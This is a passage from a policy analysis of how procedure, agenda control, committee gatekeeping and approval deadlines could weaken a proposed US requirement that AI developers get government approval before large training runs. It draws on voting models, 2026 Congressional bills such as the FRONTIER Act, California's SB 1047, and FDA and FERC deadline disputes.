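If all six conditions hold, the developer is in the same position as the Oregon school officials, and an approver who wants a run of 4 ends up agreeing to one of 8.

In *Certified Safe*, the developer clearly controls the plan's content, because the agency checks the plan but doesn't draw up one of its own. *Policy Development Monopolies* analyses the general case, in which only one actor has the skill to write good proposals. That actor can write them to suit itself and leave little benefit for the people who decide. The paper considers three remedies: the decision-makers can build up their own expertise, hand authority to an agent whose preferences pull the other way, or encourage rival proposers.

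An AI regulator would find the first of these difficult because, as Smith described, government is short of machine-learning expertise. Rival proposers would help only indirectly. A rival's safer plan shows what is feasible, but the approver can't approve one company's run and have another carry it out.

The ban on amendments is the weakest premise, at least for *Certified Safe*, the most detailed scheme. Under that scheme, the agency talks with the developer before the application is submitted, and the Board keeps the power to halt the run. An agency that can tell a developer what it would approve almost has the power to amend, and conditional approval, discussed below as a remedy, would make that power explicit. The premise is more plausible if the approver is a court, or a group of states that must vote on a text as it stands.

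Whether the approver fears the fallback of no run depends on what people blame the approver for. If Congress holds hearings about accidents but never about cancelled research, the agency may be comfortable with no run. An agency that also has to keep the country ahead of its rivals would find it much harder to refuse.

Unlike the Oregon officials, a developer can also influence the fallback, for example by training the model abroad or doing a run just under the threshold. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks 1990) extended the proposer model to cases where only the proposer knows what would happen after a refusal. Suppose the developer hints that it will do the full run of 10 in another country if the approver refuses, and the approver thinks there is an even chance that this is true. Refusing would then lead to either no run, which is 4 units from the approver's ideal,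 or a run of 10, which is 6 units away. If the approver's dissatisfaction grows in proportion to distance, refusal is as bad on average as an outcome 5 units away, so it will accept a run of 9. That is one unit more than it would accept without the hint, even if the developer was bluffing.

Banks adds a complication that favours the approver. A sensible approver can infer some of what the proposer knows from the proposal. A developer certain that it could move abroad would have little reason to ask for less than 10, so a request for 9 may suggest a bluff.

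Timing, which the 1978 model leaves out, can make the fallback look worse. If a developer applies only after it has bought the chips and built the data centre, a refusal leaves billions of dollars of equipment idle. The run is no safer than it would have been a year earlier, but the approver will find a refusal harder to defend. *Certified Safe* reduces the problem by having the developer report its intended compute at the end of planning. The approver can also affect timing by answering slowly, and who gains from the delay depends on the silence rule.

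The 1978 model assumes that officials know exactly what voters will accept. Real officials had to guess, and guessing too high lost them votes. Ladha and colleagues estimated that asking for $50 per pupil too much cut the expected Yes vote in a first referendum from 53.5 to 44.6 per cent. A developer that doesn't know whether the approver's limit is 8 or 6 has a similar reason to ask for less.

An approver's ignorance helps the developer. Oregon gave its school districts state aid, but Ladha and colleagues found that voters behaved almost exactly as if the aid did not exist. They agreed to the local taxes they would have paid without it, so each dollar of aid became an extra dollar of spending. That raised proposed budgets by roughly 30 per cent, a bigger effect than the 14 per cent associated with a low fallback.

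An approver that knows a run's compute but not how much the developer has improved its methods could make the same kind of mistake, approving what looks like a run of 5 and getting a model it would have expected from a run of 7. The verified forecasts and checkpoints in *Certified Safe* would make this mistake less likely, but a rule that relied on the developer's own description of its methods would not.

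The last assumption is that there is only one round. If a refused developer can apply again, the approver's fallback is whatever it expects to be offered next. If the approver is confident that the developer will respond to a refusal of 8 by proposing 6, it has no reason to accept more than 6 now, except to avoid delay. In theory, repetition should therefore weaken the proposer. In *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, Romer and Rosenthal (1979) extended their model to a sequence of votes with uncertain turnout. The extended model implied that officials would start high and lower their proposals after each defeat.

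Most of the Oregon officials whose first budget failed cut their next request by little or nothing. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed their first proposal and 42 had to try again. Sixteen of the 42 proposed the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut their request by more than 2 per cent. Even so, 25 districts passed a budget on the second vote, 13 on the third and the last four on the fourth.

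Ladha and colleagues suggest that more supporters turned out for the later votes, and that some opponents changed their minds as the school closures approached. They cite Rubinfeld's 1977 study of a Michigan district where voters rejected a budget and then passed an identical one. Turnout was higher in the second vote, and more women with school-age children voted.

A single agency is in a stronger position than thousands of voters who can't coordinate. It can announce that it will refuse anything above 4 and build a reputation for doing so, while a developer with idle chips loses money every month. But the Oregon votes are a reason not to assume that the proposer always gives way first. If the pressure to approve grows with each refusal, a developer can simply resubmit.

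The analogy holds only in part. An agency that can set conditions and see applications early should do much better than Oregon's voters did. The run of 8 looks like an upper limit for cases where a refusal is binding and the developer has no credible alternative to permission. The developer's advantage in information is harder to remove, because it would remain even if the approver could rewrite the whole application.

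### The order of votes

A legislature or commission often has more than two options, and the order in which it votes on them can settle the result. Suppose three legislators are choosing between approval before training, a release gate and no rule at all. Adams prefers approval, then the release gate, then no rule. Brown prefers the release gate, then no rule, then approval. Clark prefers no rule, but would choose approval if there had to be one, because a gate after training comes too late to stop theft of the weights.

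Adams and Clark prefer approval to the release gate. Adams and Brown prefer the release gate to no rule. Brown and Clark prefer no rule to approval. Each option therefore loses a majority vote to one of the others.

If the chair holds the first vote between approval and the release gate, approval wins and then loses to having no rule. If the first vote is between the release gate and having no rule, the gate wins and then loses to approval. The option that enters last wins, and the chair can choose which one that is. The test for procedural evasion gives no clear answer here, because the legislators' preferences don't establish what they would have decided on the merits.

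Such circles are common in theory once a policy has more than one dimension, and an approval law has several, including the threshold, the deadline and the penalties. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that a series of majority votes can lead from almost any such policy to almost any other. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) found that this result needs only weak assumptions about what people want. The votes can even end at a policy that everyone likes less than some available alternative.

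The 1976 result assumes that members vote sincerely, for whichever option they prefer in each pair. Members who look ahead can do better by voting strategically. If Adams sees that approval will lose to having no rule in the final vote, he can vote for the release gate in the first round. The gate then wins both votes, and he gets his second choice instead of his last. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987) argues that strategic voting is an incomplete protection. It allows for the more varied agendas that Congress uses and finds that the agenda matters more than earlier work had suggested, even when members vote strategically.

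*Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, is more reassuring. It argues that plausible agendas will probably lead to outcomes near the centre of members' views, even if other outcomes are possible in principle. A chair who wanted an extreme outcome would need a series of votes that looked contrived, and members would presumably notice.

There is experimental evidence that much simpler agendas work. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, began with a flying club they both belonged to, which had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Discussion had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly and were to decide by majority vote at one meeting. Plott and Levine had the chance to shape the agenda.

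In the agendas Plott and Levine studied, members vote between groups of options rather than complete options, and the losing group drops out. A member has to decide how to judge a group. She might pick the one that contains her favourite option or avoid the one that contains the option she most dislikes. Plott and Levine assumed that each member follows one of several such rules with some probability, and could then predict the outcome of a given series of questions.

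They then tested the theory on laboratory committees and concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". Members of those early committees could hardly talk to one another, an obvious weakness for learning about legislatures. A follow-up paper, *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), treats the result as clearly true where communication is restricted in this way, and leaves open how much further it extends. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* likewise says that nobody yet knew in what range of circumstances the agenda has this much influence.

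*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, describes an experiment in which chairs arranged the order of a series of proposals in their own favour and members did little to punish them. The chairs returned other people's support more often than ordinary members did, which seems to have made members more tolerant.

### Keeping the question off the table

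The simplest way to use an agenda is to keep something off it. Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay gave the standard analysis of this gatekeeping in 1983. A committee that controls whether a bill reaches the full chamber has to predict what the chamber would do with the bill and compare that result with existing law.

Suppose the strictness of an approval law is measured on a scale where 0 is present law, which requires no approval. A majority of the chamber wants 4, and the committee wants 1. If the committee releases a bill that the chamber can amend, the chamber will change it to a 4, three units from what the committee wants. Present law is only one unit away, so the committee holds the bill back, and the majority never gets to vote on a law it would have passed.

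The power to amend protected the approver in the training example, but here it leads the committee to withhold the bill. If the chamber could not amend, the committee would release a bill at 1, and the chamber would pass it because 1 is closer to 4 than 0 is. The majority would get a weak law instead of no law. Similarly, a developer that already has permission for a run of 5 won't submit a new application if it expects the approver to cut it to 4.

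*Setting the Agenda* (2005), by Gary Cox and Mathew McCubbins, argues that the majority party's leaders decide which bills reach the floor and hold back those that most of their own members oppose, including some that would pass with votes from the other party.

Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, surveyed government institutions and concluded that written rules giving one actor the sole right to block a proposal are rare or don't exist. They also found that a body would do better to give that actor an ordinary veto instead. In the example above, if the committee had a veto, the chamber could pass a law at 2. The committee would find that law no worse than the existing one, and the majority would prefer it.

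Committees may instead draw much of their strength from the end of the process. *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power* (1987) traces it to the conference where members of both chambers of Congress settle the differences between their versions of a bill. A committee whose members sit in that conference can still alter or block the chamber's changes to its bill. The House also has procedures for taking a bill away from a committee that won't release it. If a majority could use such a procedure but doesn't, the committee's failure to release the bill is weaker evidence that it thwarted the majority, though members may also have held back to keep their leaders' goodwill.

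## How approval bills are stopped or weakened before a vote

Congress has not yet voted on a bill that would require approval before an AI training run. The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest, and it has been in committee since September 2026. The best evidence on how procedure might stop such a bill therefore comes from milder AI bills, which must go through the same stages.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the most ambitious of these, the Great American AI Act. They released it as a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June 2026 and invited comments before formally introducing it (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents and hire outside auditors, but not to get approval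 before training.

### Referral: one draft, eight committees

Each House committee has jurisdiction over certain subjects, and the Speaker refers a new bill to every committee whose subjects it touches. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees as a single bill. Besides rules for AI developers, it included higher penalties for fraud committed with AI, notices for workers who lose their jobs to AI, grants for training teachers, and a study of liquid cooling in data centres, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The Speaker can set a deadline for the secondary committees. Without one, a committee can hold up the whole bill over its own small part.

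Obernolte and Trahan therefore split the draft into 11 bills and sent each to the committee responsible for its subject. Saxena reports that 11 bills cleared the House Science Committee in July. The committee's own records, in House Science Committee Democrats' *Full Committee Markup of Ten AI Bills*, list ten, and the policy news site Legis1 dates the session to 25 June. The committee's count is probably right, since the eleventh bill would be the one with the safety rules, which went to a different committee.

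The split let the popular parts move without waiting for the disputed ones. Supporters of the safety rules also lost some bargaining power, because members who wanted the research money no longer had to accept those rules to get it. Judging by House Science Committee Republicans' *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, none of the ten bills puts a binding duty on AI developers. They offer scholarships, computing power for researchers, and voluntary standards. One would set up a federal centre to evaluate AI security risks but forbid it to regulate, make rules or enforce them. In the June draft, a similarly named centre would have licensed the auditors. Under the new bill, the centre could test a model but could not act as an approver unless Congress changed the law.

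None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September, when Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow". *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026), a survey of AI legislation published on 4 December, mentions no floor vote on them. Some of the ten had been approved in committee before. Axios (2024) reported that the same committee approved the CREATE AI Act, the LIFT AI Act and two others in September 2024, and that a Senate committee had also approved the CREATE AI Act. All four were back in committee two years later.

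Of the bills that never got a vote, these have the strongest case for having had majority support. If the House would have passed them, their failure in 2024 meets the test for procedural evasion, and a lapse in January would meet it again. But they regulate nobody, so their failure mostly shows that even easy bills can expire without a vote. It is harder to judge whether a bill with real opponents would have passed.

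### Hearing and markup: the FRONTIER Act

The draft's safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, and also to the Science Committee for a period the Speaker would set later. As of 9 September, that referral was the bill's latest recorded step.

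A committee normally holds a hearing next to take testimony, then a markup, where members amend the bill and vote on sending it to the full House. The chair decides whether and when to schedule either. Obernolte and Trahan both sit on Energy and Commerce (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026), but neither chairs it. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a co-sponsor, wanted a markup in September (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. The pieces could then be recombined for a floor vote in December. It is unclear whether the hearing took place.

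By the end of November, Trahan and Obernolte's partnership on the bill was in doubt. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes.

Broad opposition explains the June draft's poor prospects more simply than gatekeeping does. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft the day it appeared. Steve Scalise, the Republican majority leader, said he would look to the Energy and Commerce chair, Brett Guthrie, for AI legislation rather than to Obernolte. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA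 Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, many observers thought the draft would not get out of committee, citing this opposition rather than the calendar.

Still, the FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That is far too few to show majority support.

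A markup can give better evidence of support than a list of co-sponsors, but often it doesn't. At the Science Committee's markup, members adopted 19 of 30 amendments by voice vote, which doesn't record how each member voted. Sponsors withdrew another nine. Only two amendments, both to a bill on AI education, went to a recorded vote, and both lost. Legis1 also reports that some Democrats complained that the committee had blocked their priorities from consideration. If a member had offered and then withdrawn an amendment requiring approval before training, there would be no record of how many members supported it.

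### The floor, the Senate and the president

Once a bill leaves committee, the majority party's leaders decide whether the House will vote on it. On 15 September, a bipartisan group of ten members asked them to take up AI safeguards quickly. The House was about to leave until after the midterm elections, and FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reports that it left a day early because Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled Thursday's votes. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reports that by then 107 Democrats had also asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes. That was slightly under half of the 218 votes needed for a majority of the full House, and signing the request did not commit them to supporting an approval requirement.

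Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the leaders found time for other bills. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which would have state regulators consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need. A package to speed up federal construction permits, unveiled in September, was ready for a House vote by 30 November. Neenan (2026) reports in *Senate Permitting Package Teed Up for House Floor Vote* that the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of House debates, voted down every Democratic amendment before sending the package to the floor. Jim McGovern, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the House was skipping the usual hearings and markups on a complicated bill.

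Leaders who want a bill can therefore bypass the early stages and stop the House from changing it. If the FRONTIER Act reached the floor on the same terms, a majority that wanted to require approval before training could not amend the bill to do so.

In the Senate, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate before the chamber can vote on the bill itself. The permitting package cleared this step in November by 73 votes to 25. Senate Democrats blocked the Ratepayer Protection Act at the same step on a vote of 57 to 43, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Fifty-seven votes are enough to pass a bill, but three too few to end debate.

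An approval bill that fails for lack of the 60 votes needed to end debate would usually count as a case of procedural evasion. The senators voted only on whether to stop debating, and a majority was ready to go on to the bill. The Senate did choose to require 60 votes, so one might argue that a bill with 57 has simply lost, but the requirement is for ending debate, and a bare majority can pass the bill once debate is over. A failed vote to end debate is at least public, with every senator's name on the roll call, whereas a committee chair can block a bill without any recorded vote by never scheduling it.

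The last stopping point is the president's veto, which is a decision on the merits. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* reports that President Donald Trump argued on 14 September that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China. An expected veto can also stop a bill before the president has to reject it, since leaders may not want to use floor time on a bill that will never become law.

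Under the Constitution, a bill becomes law if the president neither signs nor vetoes it within ten days, not counting Sundays. But if he can't return the bill because Congress has adjourned, it dies. A bill passed in the last days of December could therefore fail without a veto message.

### What changes in January

The November elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most of the relevant new committee chairs are known, though none is official until the new Congress opens on 3 January 2027 (The Rio Times, *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape*, 2026). Frank Pallone is in line to replace Guthrie as chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee (Keith, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*, 2026). Zoe Lofgren is poised to lead the Science Committee and lists AI among her priorities (FedScoop, *House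 Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*).

| Stopping point | Until 3 January 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Referral in the House | Speaker Mike Johnson, Republican | Hakeem Jeffries, Democrat (expected) |
| Hearing and markup, Energy and Commerce | Brett Guthrie, Republican | Frank Pallone, Democrat (expected) |
| Hearing and markup, House Science | Brian Babin, Republican | Zoe Lofgren, Democrat (expected) |
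| Hearing and markup, Senate Commerce | Republican chair | Maria Cantwell, Democrat (expected) |
| Floor schedule, both chambers | Republican leaders | Democratic leaders |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 votes | 60 votes, four more than the Democrats have |
| Veto | Donald Trump | Donald Trump |

Democrats will control every stage up to the Senate's 60-vote threshold. In the House, an approval bill could pass without Republican votes even if 41 Democrats opposed it. In the Senate, supporters would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Democrats are 31 short of that in the House and 11 short in the Senate.

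Republican chairs will no longer be the reason an approval bill gets no hearing. If a bill stays in committee through 2027, Democrats will be responsible for the delay.

The new majority could also get around the veto by attaching AI rules to a bill the president badly wants. Members of both parties are already trying this with limits on chip exports. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and Jeffries both support adding such limits to the annual defence bill. An approval requirement would be a much bigger addition, and leaders would have to be willing to risk the defence bill for it.

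### The dispute over a new AI committee

Because so many committees deal with AI, some Democrats want a new one. In October, Jeffries declined to rule out a select committee on AI, a special panel outside the existing structure. Some incoming chairs then lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee with members from both chambers. On 1 December he lost the race for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. The Associated Press reports that lawmakers have not decided whether to create a new Senate committee.

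The June draft faced eight committees. A single AI committee could handle an approval bill on its own, but its chair would have the power to stop any such bill. Much would depend on whether the committee could send bills to the floor. The House's select committee on China can investigate and make recommendations, but it can't send bills to the floor. An AI committee with the same limits would add hearings, and the chairs of the existing committees would keep all their power to block bills.

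In a letter described in Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*, more than 50 advocacy groups asked party leaders to keep allies of the large technology companies from chairing the relevant committees. The groups evidently think the choice of chair could decide what Congress gets to vote on.

### California's SB 1047: weakened by amendment, then vetoed

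By contrast, California's SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, reached the end of the process. The Washington Post reported at the time that the bill would require companies training the most powerful models to test them for unsafe behaviour, protect them against hacking and keep the ability to shut them down. Companies would have disclosed their testing to the state's Department of Technology, and a new division there would have overseen them, but they would not have needed its permission to train.

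Legislators removed the division by amendment in August 2024, then passed the rest of the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month and published his reasons. The veto was an open decision on the merits, not procedural evasion.

The removal of the division is harder to classify. Members who voted for the final bill may only have preferred a weaker law to none, so their votes don't show whether they would have kept the division. If a majority wanted to keep it but never got to vote on it separately, procedure changed the bill without killing it. If the bill couldn't have won enough votes with the division in it, the amendment was an ordinary compromise. Supporters of an approval bill should expect the same ambiguity, because the approver is the expensive part of the bill and so an obvious thing to bargain away.

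Wiener won a seat in Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's list of his federal proposals includes independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, but no requirement to get permission before training.

### Blocking state laws before a federal law is ready

Congress can also pre-empt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal one. The June draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models, but not laws on how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be among those affected. The draft would presumably also have blocked any state law requiring approval before training, since training is part of development.

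The federal replacement would take time to set up, because under the draft a federal centre had to license auditors before they could check anybody's work. If that took 18 months (an invented figure), half of the three years would pass with the state laws suspended and no licensed auditors. Splitting a package into separate bills adds the risk that the ban on state laws passes without the replacement.

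Companies have a reason to want a federal law while states are free to act, because one national rule is easier to follow than many different ones. The Washington Post made this point in 2024, when legislators in 44 states were considering 407 AI bills. Once Congress has blocked the state laws, companies can oppose the federal replacement without risking having to follow many different state rules.

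Congress is entitled to decide that AI development is a federal matter, and a vote to pre-empt state laws is a decision on the merits. Pre-emption becomes procedural evasion if members block state laws on the promise of a federal rule and a committee then holds back that rule when a majority would have passed it. Trahan's rewrite would reduce this danger by overriding only state laws that are less strict than the federal one, so a state approval requirement would probably survive.

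### Audits and studies in place of approval

An approval bill can also lose its approval requirement but keep its other provisions. Audits are the most likely substitute. Under the June draft, the government would have licensed auditors, not developers, and a developer could have continued training while an auditor checked its safety plan.

The FRONTIER Act goes further in one respect. Crowell & Moring report that the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". This could stop a training run, but only if the government finds the danger and acts, whereas under *Certified Safe* a run could not start without the agency's approval.

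Developers have to do even less when Congress orders a study. The June draft directed the Government Accountability Office, which does research for Congress, to report on the security of model weights, a subject that any approver would need to understand. It also ordered a report on federal rules that hold back AI innovation. The findings might help Congress design an approval system later, but until they arrive, members who don't want to vote on one can say they are waiting for the evidence.

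These substitutions count as procedural evasion only if a majority would have passed the stricter version. That can happen when the chamber can't amend a committee's weak bill, as in the earlier example. Nothing so far suggests that Obernolte and Trahan removed approval from their draft to get around a majority that wanted it. They appear to have written the strictest bill they thought both parties might accept, though some members still found it too strict and others found it too weak.

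### Missing votes or a missing majority?

Committees may be holding back a bill to require approval before training simply because it lacks majority support. The Associated Press lists the leading proposals in Congress as federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, incident reports and transparency rules, with some members also wanting a "kill switch". Permission to train is not on the list, and even on the milder ideas there was no consensus about what should go into a final law. Ted Lieu, who co-leads the House Democrats' AI commission, told Roll Call that Congress has to build agreement among members and outside groups before it can pass anything.

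Existing polls don't show whether Americans want companies to need approval before very large training runs. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and an exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Someone could give either answer and still prefer audits to approval, or be thinking mainly about electricity bills. It would be more useful for pollsters to ask whether a company should need a federal agency's permission before it starts training a very large model, with audits, a release gate and no new rule as the alternatives. They should ask some respondents the same question after telling them about possible drawbacks, such as delay and competition from China. Even then, members of Congress might not share the public's opinion.

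A recorded vote would be better evidence, ideally on an amendment adding an approval requirement to the FRONTIER Act or its successor, because members would then be choosing directly between approval and audits. The result would still need careful interpretation. Members who are certain of a veto can support approval knowing it will not become law, and opponents of the whole bill might vote for the amendment hoping to make the bill impossible to pass.

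House members can use a discharge petition, which needs 218 signatures, to take a bill away from a committee. This is another way to test whether the committee is holding back a bill that a majority supports. Getting all 218 signatures would be strong evidence that it is. Falling short would be much weaker evidence that the bill lacks a majority, because from January most supporters of approval would have to defy their own party's leaders to sign.

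## Delay, deadlines and what happens when the approver stays silent

If approval becomes a legal requirement, the approver may miss the deadline for deciding on a developer's application to start a training run because it is short of staff, evenly split or in no hurry. The silence rule then determines whether the developer may start training (deemed approval) or may not (deemed refusal).

If the approver's silence counts as a refusal, the developer is left with the fallback outcome, just as it would be after an actual refusal. If silence counts as approval, the developer gets everything it applied for, including whatever the approver would have cut.

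The deadline can also move. An approver that asks the developer for more information may pause the clock until the answer arrives, or restart it from zero at that point. Suppose the approver has 90 days, sends a question on day 80 and gets the answer on day 110. It then has ten days left if the clock was paused, until day 120, or a full 90 days if the clock restarted, until day 200.

### Four applications at once

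An office might need 60 days to review an application, handle only one at a time and have a 90-day deadline for each. If four developers applied on the same day, the reviews would end on days 60, 120, 180 and 240, but all four deadlines would fall on day 90. By then the office would have decided the first application, be halfway through the second and not have opened the other two.

| Rule | First application | Other three applications | Longest wait for an outcome |
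|---|---|---|---|
| Deemed approval | Decided on day 60 | Runs start on day 90, unreviewed | 90 days |
| Deemed refusal | Decided on day 60 | Runs blocked on day 90, unreviewed | 90 days |
| Each clock starts when its review starts | Decided on day 60 | Decided on days 120, 180 and 240 | 240 days |

In the last case the office never misses a deadline, because each review takes 60 of the 90 days allowed. Its annual report could show perfect compliance in a year when one developer waited eight months. The developer would wait just as long under a scheme with no deadlines, such as the one in *Certified Safe*.

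This office can complete six reviews a year and received only four applications, but they all came at once. That could easily happen in AI if several companies were waiting for the same generation of chips or hurrying to match a rival. Hiring enough reviewers to meet the deadline would be expensive. With two review teams, two runs would still reach day 90 without a finished review. The office would need four teams, each of which would then have nothing to do for ten months.

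Under deemed approval, a training run is approved if the reviewers miss their deadline, so delay helps the developer. The developer has reason to file when the reviewers are busy, to send them more documents than they can read in time, and to answer their questions slowly if the deadline isn't paused while they wait.

Under deemed refusal, delay helps anyone who wants the run stopped, such as an approver who would rather not defend a refusal in public or a competitor who fills the queue with its own applications. But the rule also gives the applicant a strong reason to hand over complete information quickly, which is useful because the developer knows far more about the run than the approver does. Developers lose out when their acceptable runs never get an answer.

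Deemed approval can also change what developers ask for. In the earlier example, the developer wanted a run of size 10 and the approver would accept at most 8. A request for 8 always succeeds, but a request for 10 succeeds only if the deadline passes before the approver reviews it. If the developer values runs in proportion to their size, and a refusal means no run, it should ask for 10 once the chance of going unreviewed exceeds 80 per cent. That chance is 75 per cent with four applications in random order and 83 per cent with six, so a long enough queue would encourage developers to request larger runs.

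### Hurrying, or stopping the clock

A real office probably wouldn't just let three deadlines pass. It could rush the reviews, but finishing all four by day 90 would leave about 22 days for each, well under half the time a proper review takes.

The best-known evidence on hurrying an approver comes from drug regulation. By 2008 the FDA was promising to decide on 90 per cent of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, no law required the agency to meet those deadlines, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

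In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, published a study of these deadlines with Zucker and Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have later safety problems than drugs that got more time and scrutiny.

The FDA replied that it could not reproduce the numbers. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency was sending the journal a detailed letter, and that deputy director Douglas Throckmorton said the differences between the two sets of data were not minor. Carpenter admitted some of the mistakes the FDA had found but said the agency's own records also contained errors. He published revised figures that July and stood by his conclusion. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*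 reports that the new figures covered 88 drugs approved near their deadlines between 1993 and 2005, with a 15 per cent chance of a severe safety problem. Such problems included those that led to a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The dispute over the records matters because 15 per cent of 88 is only about 13 drugs, and moving a few of them to another category could change the result a good deal.

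Throckmorton also pointed out that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, the drugs approved at other times are a small and possibly unusual group. Reviewers may finish the easy cases early and use all their time on the hard ones. Drugs approved near the deadline would then have more problems even if nobody had rushed. Comparing them with drugs approved after the deadline partly addresses this, since the later drugs were presumably hard cases too. The study suggests, but doesn't prove, that deadlines lead to premature approvals. Janet Woodcock, another senior FDA official, insisted that the agency would not approve a drug that wasn't ready.

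The FDA broke a promise to the industry when it missed a deadline, but the drug was not deemed approved and could not go on sale. If Carpenter is right that even this much pressure affected safety, an AI regulator would probably feel more pressure if missing a deadline allowed a training run to start.

The other response to a deadline is to stop the clock. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity transmission and wholesale power sales in the United States, stopped it twice on one proposal in 2021. A utility that wants to change its rates or terms files the change with FERC, and the change takes effect after 60 days' notice unless FERC stops it (Judges Wilkins and Rao, *Advanced Energy United, Inc. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, 2023).

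On 12 February 2021, a group of utilities in the Southeast filed a plan with FERC for an automated market that would match buyers and sellers of electricity every 15 minutes, using spare transmission capacity. They asked for it to take effect on 13 May. On 4 May, FERC's staff sent them a letter asking for more information. The utilities replied on 7 June, FERC treated the reply as an amended filing, and a new 60-day period began. On 6 August, the day that period was due to end, the staff sent another letter. The utilities answered it within three business days, which restarted the 60-day period.

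James Danly, one of the four commissioners, accused the staff of using these letters to get around the 60-day limit. In a statement FERC published, he accepted that the May letter might have been legitimate but called the August one frivolous, because the answers to all three of its questions were already in the file. Danly supported the plan, and he admitted he had used such letters himself, though sparingly. He expected the practice to fail if anyone challenged it in court, since judges had already rebuked FERC for putting off rehearing requests in a similar way.

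The overloaded AI office could copy FERC by writing to the last three developers on day 89. If they replied the next day, their clocks would restart and run until day 180. The office would finish two more reviews by then, and could restart the last developer's clock with a second letter. No run would start unreviewed, but the 90-day limit would no longer protect developers from delay.

### When silence counts as an answer

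US chemicals law used to treat a regulator's silence as approval, but no longer does. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wanted to make a new chemical had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. The EPA could extend this to 180 days, but if it took no action by the deadline, the company could start production. Congress amended the Act in 2016, and the EPA must now reach a finding on a new chemical's risks before anyone may make it. If the EPA misses its deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still reach a finding.

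Under the new rule, as under deemed refusal, the company can't start production, but its application stays pending and keeps its place in the queue. In the example of the four applications, the last three developers would get their fees back on day 90 and their decisions on days 120, 180 and 240. The refund gives the agency some reason to decide on time without letting an unreviewed product onto the market, although the fee is trivial compared with the cost of keeping a data centre idle for five months.

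Under the older kind of rule, a plan can take effect because the agency has finished its review but can't agree. This happened with the Southeastern electricity market. FERC acts by majority vote, and according to its *Notice of Filing Taking Effect by Operation of Law* (2021), it took no action by 11 October because its members were "divided two against two" on whether the plan was lawful. The plan therefore took effect the next day, eight months after the utilities first filed it, whereas under deemed refusal the same split would have blocked it.

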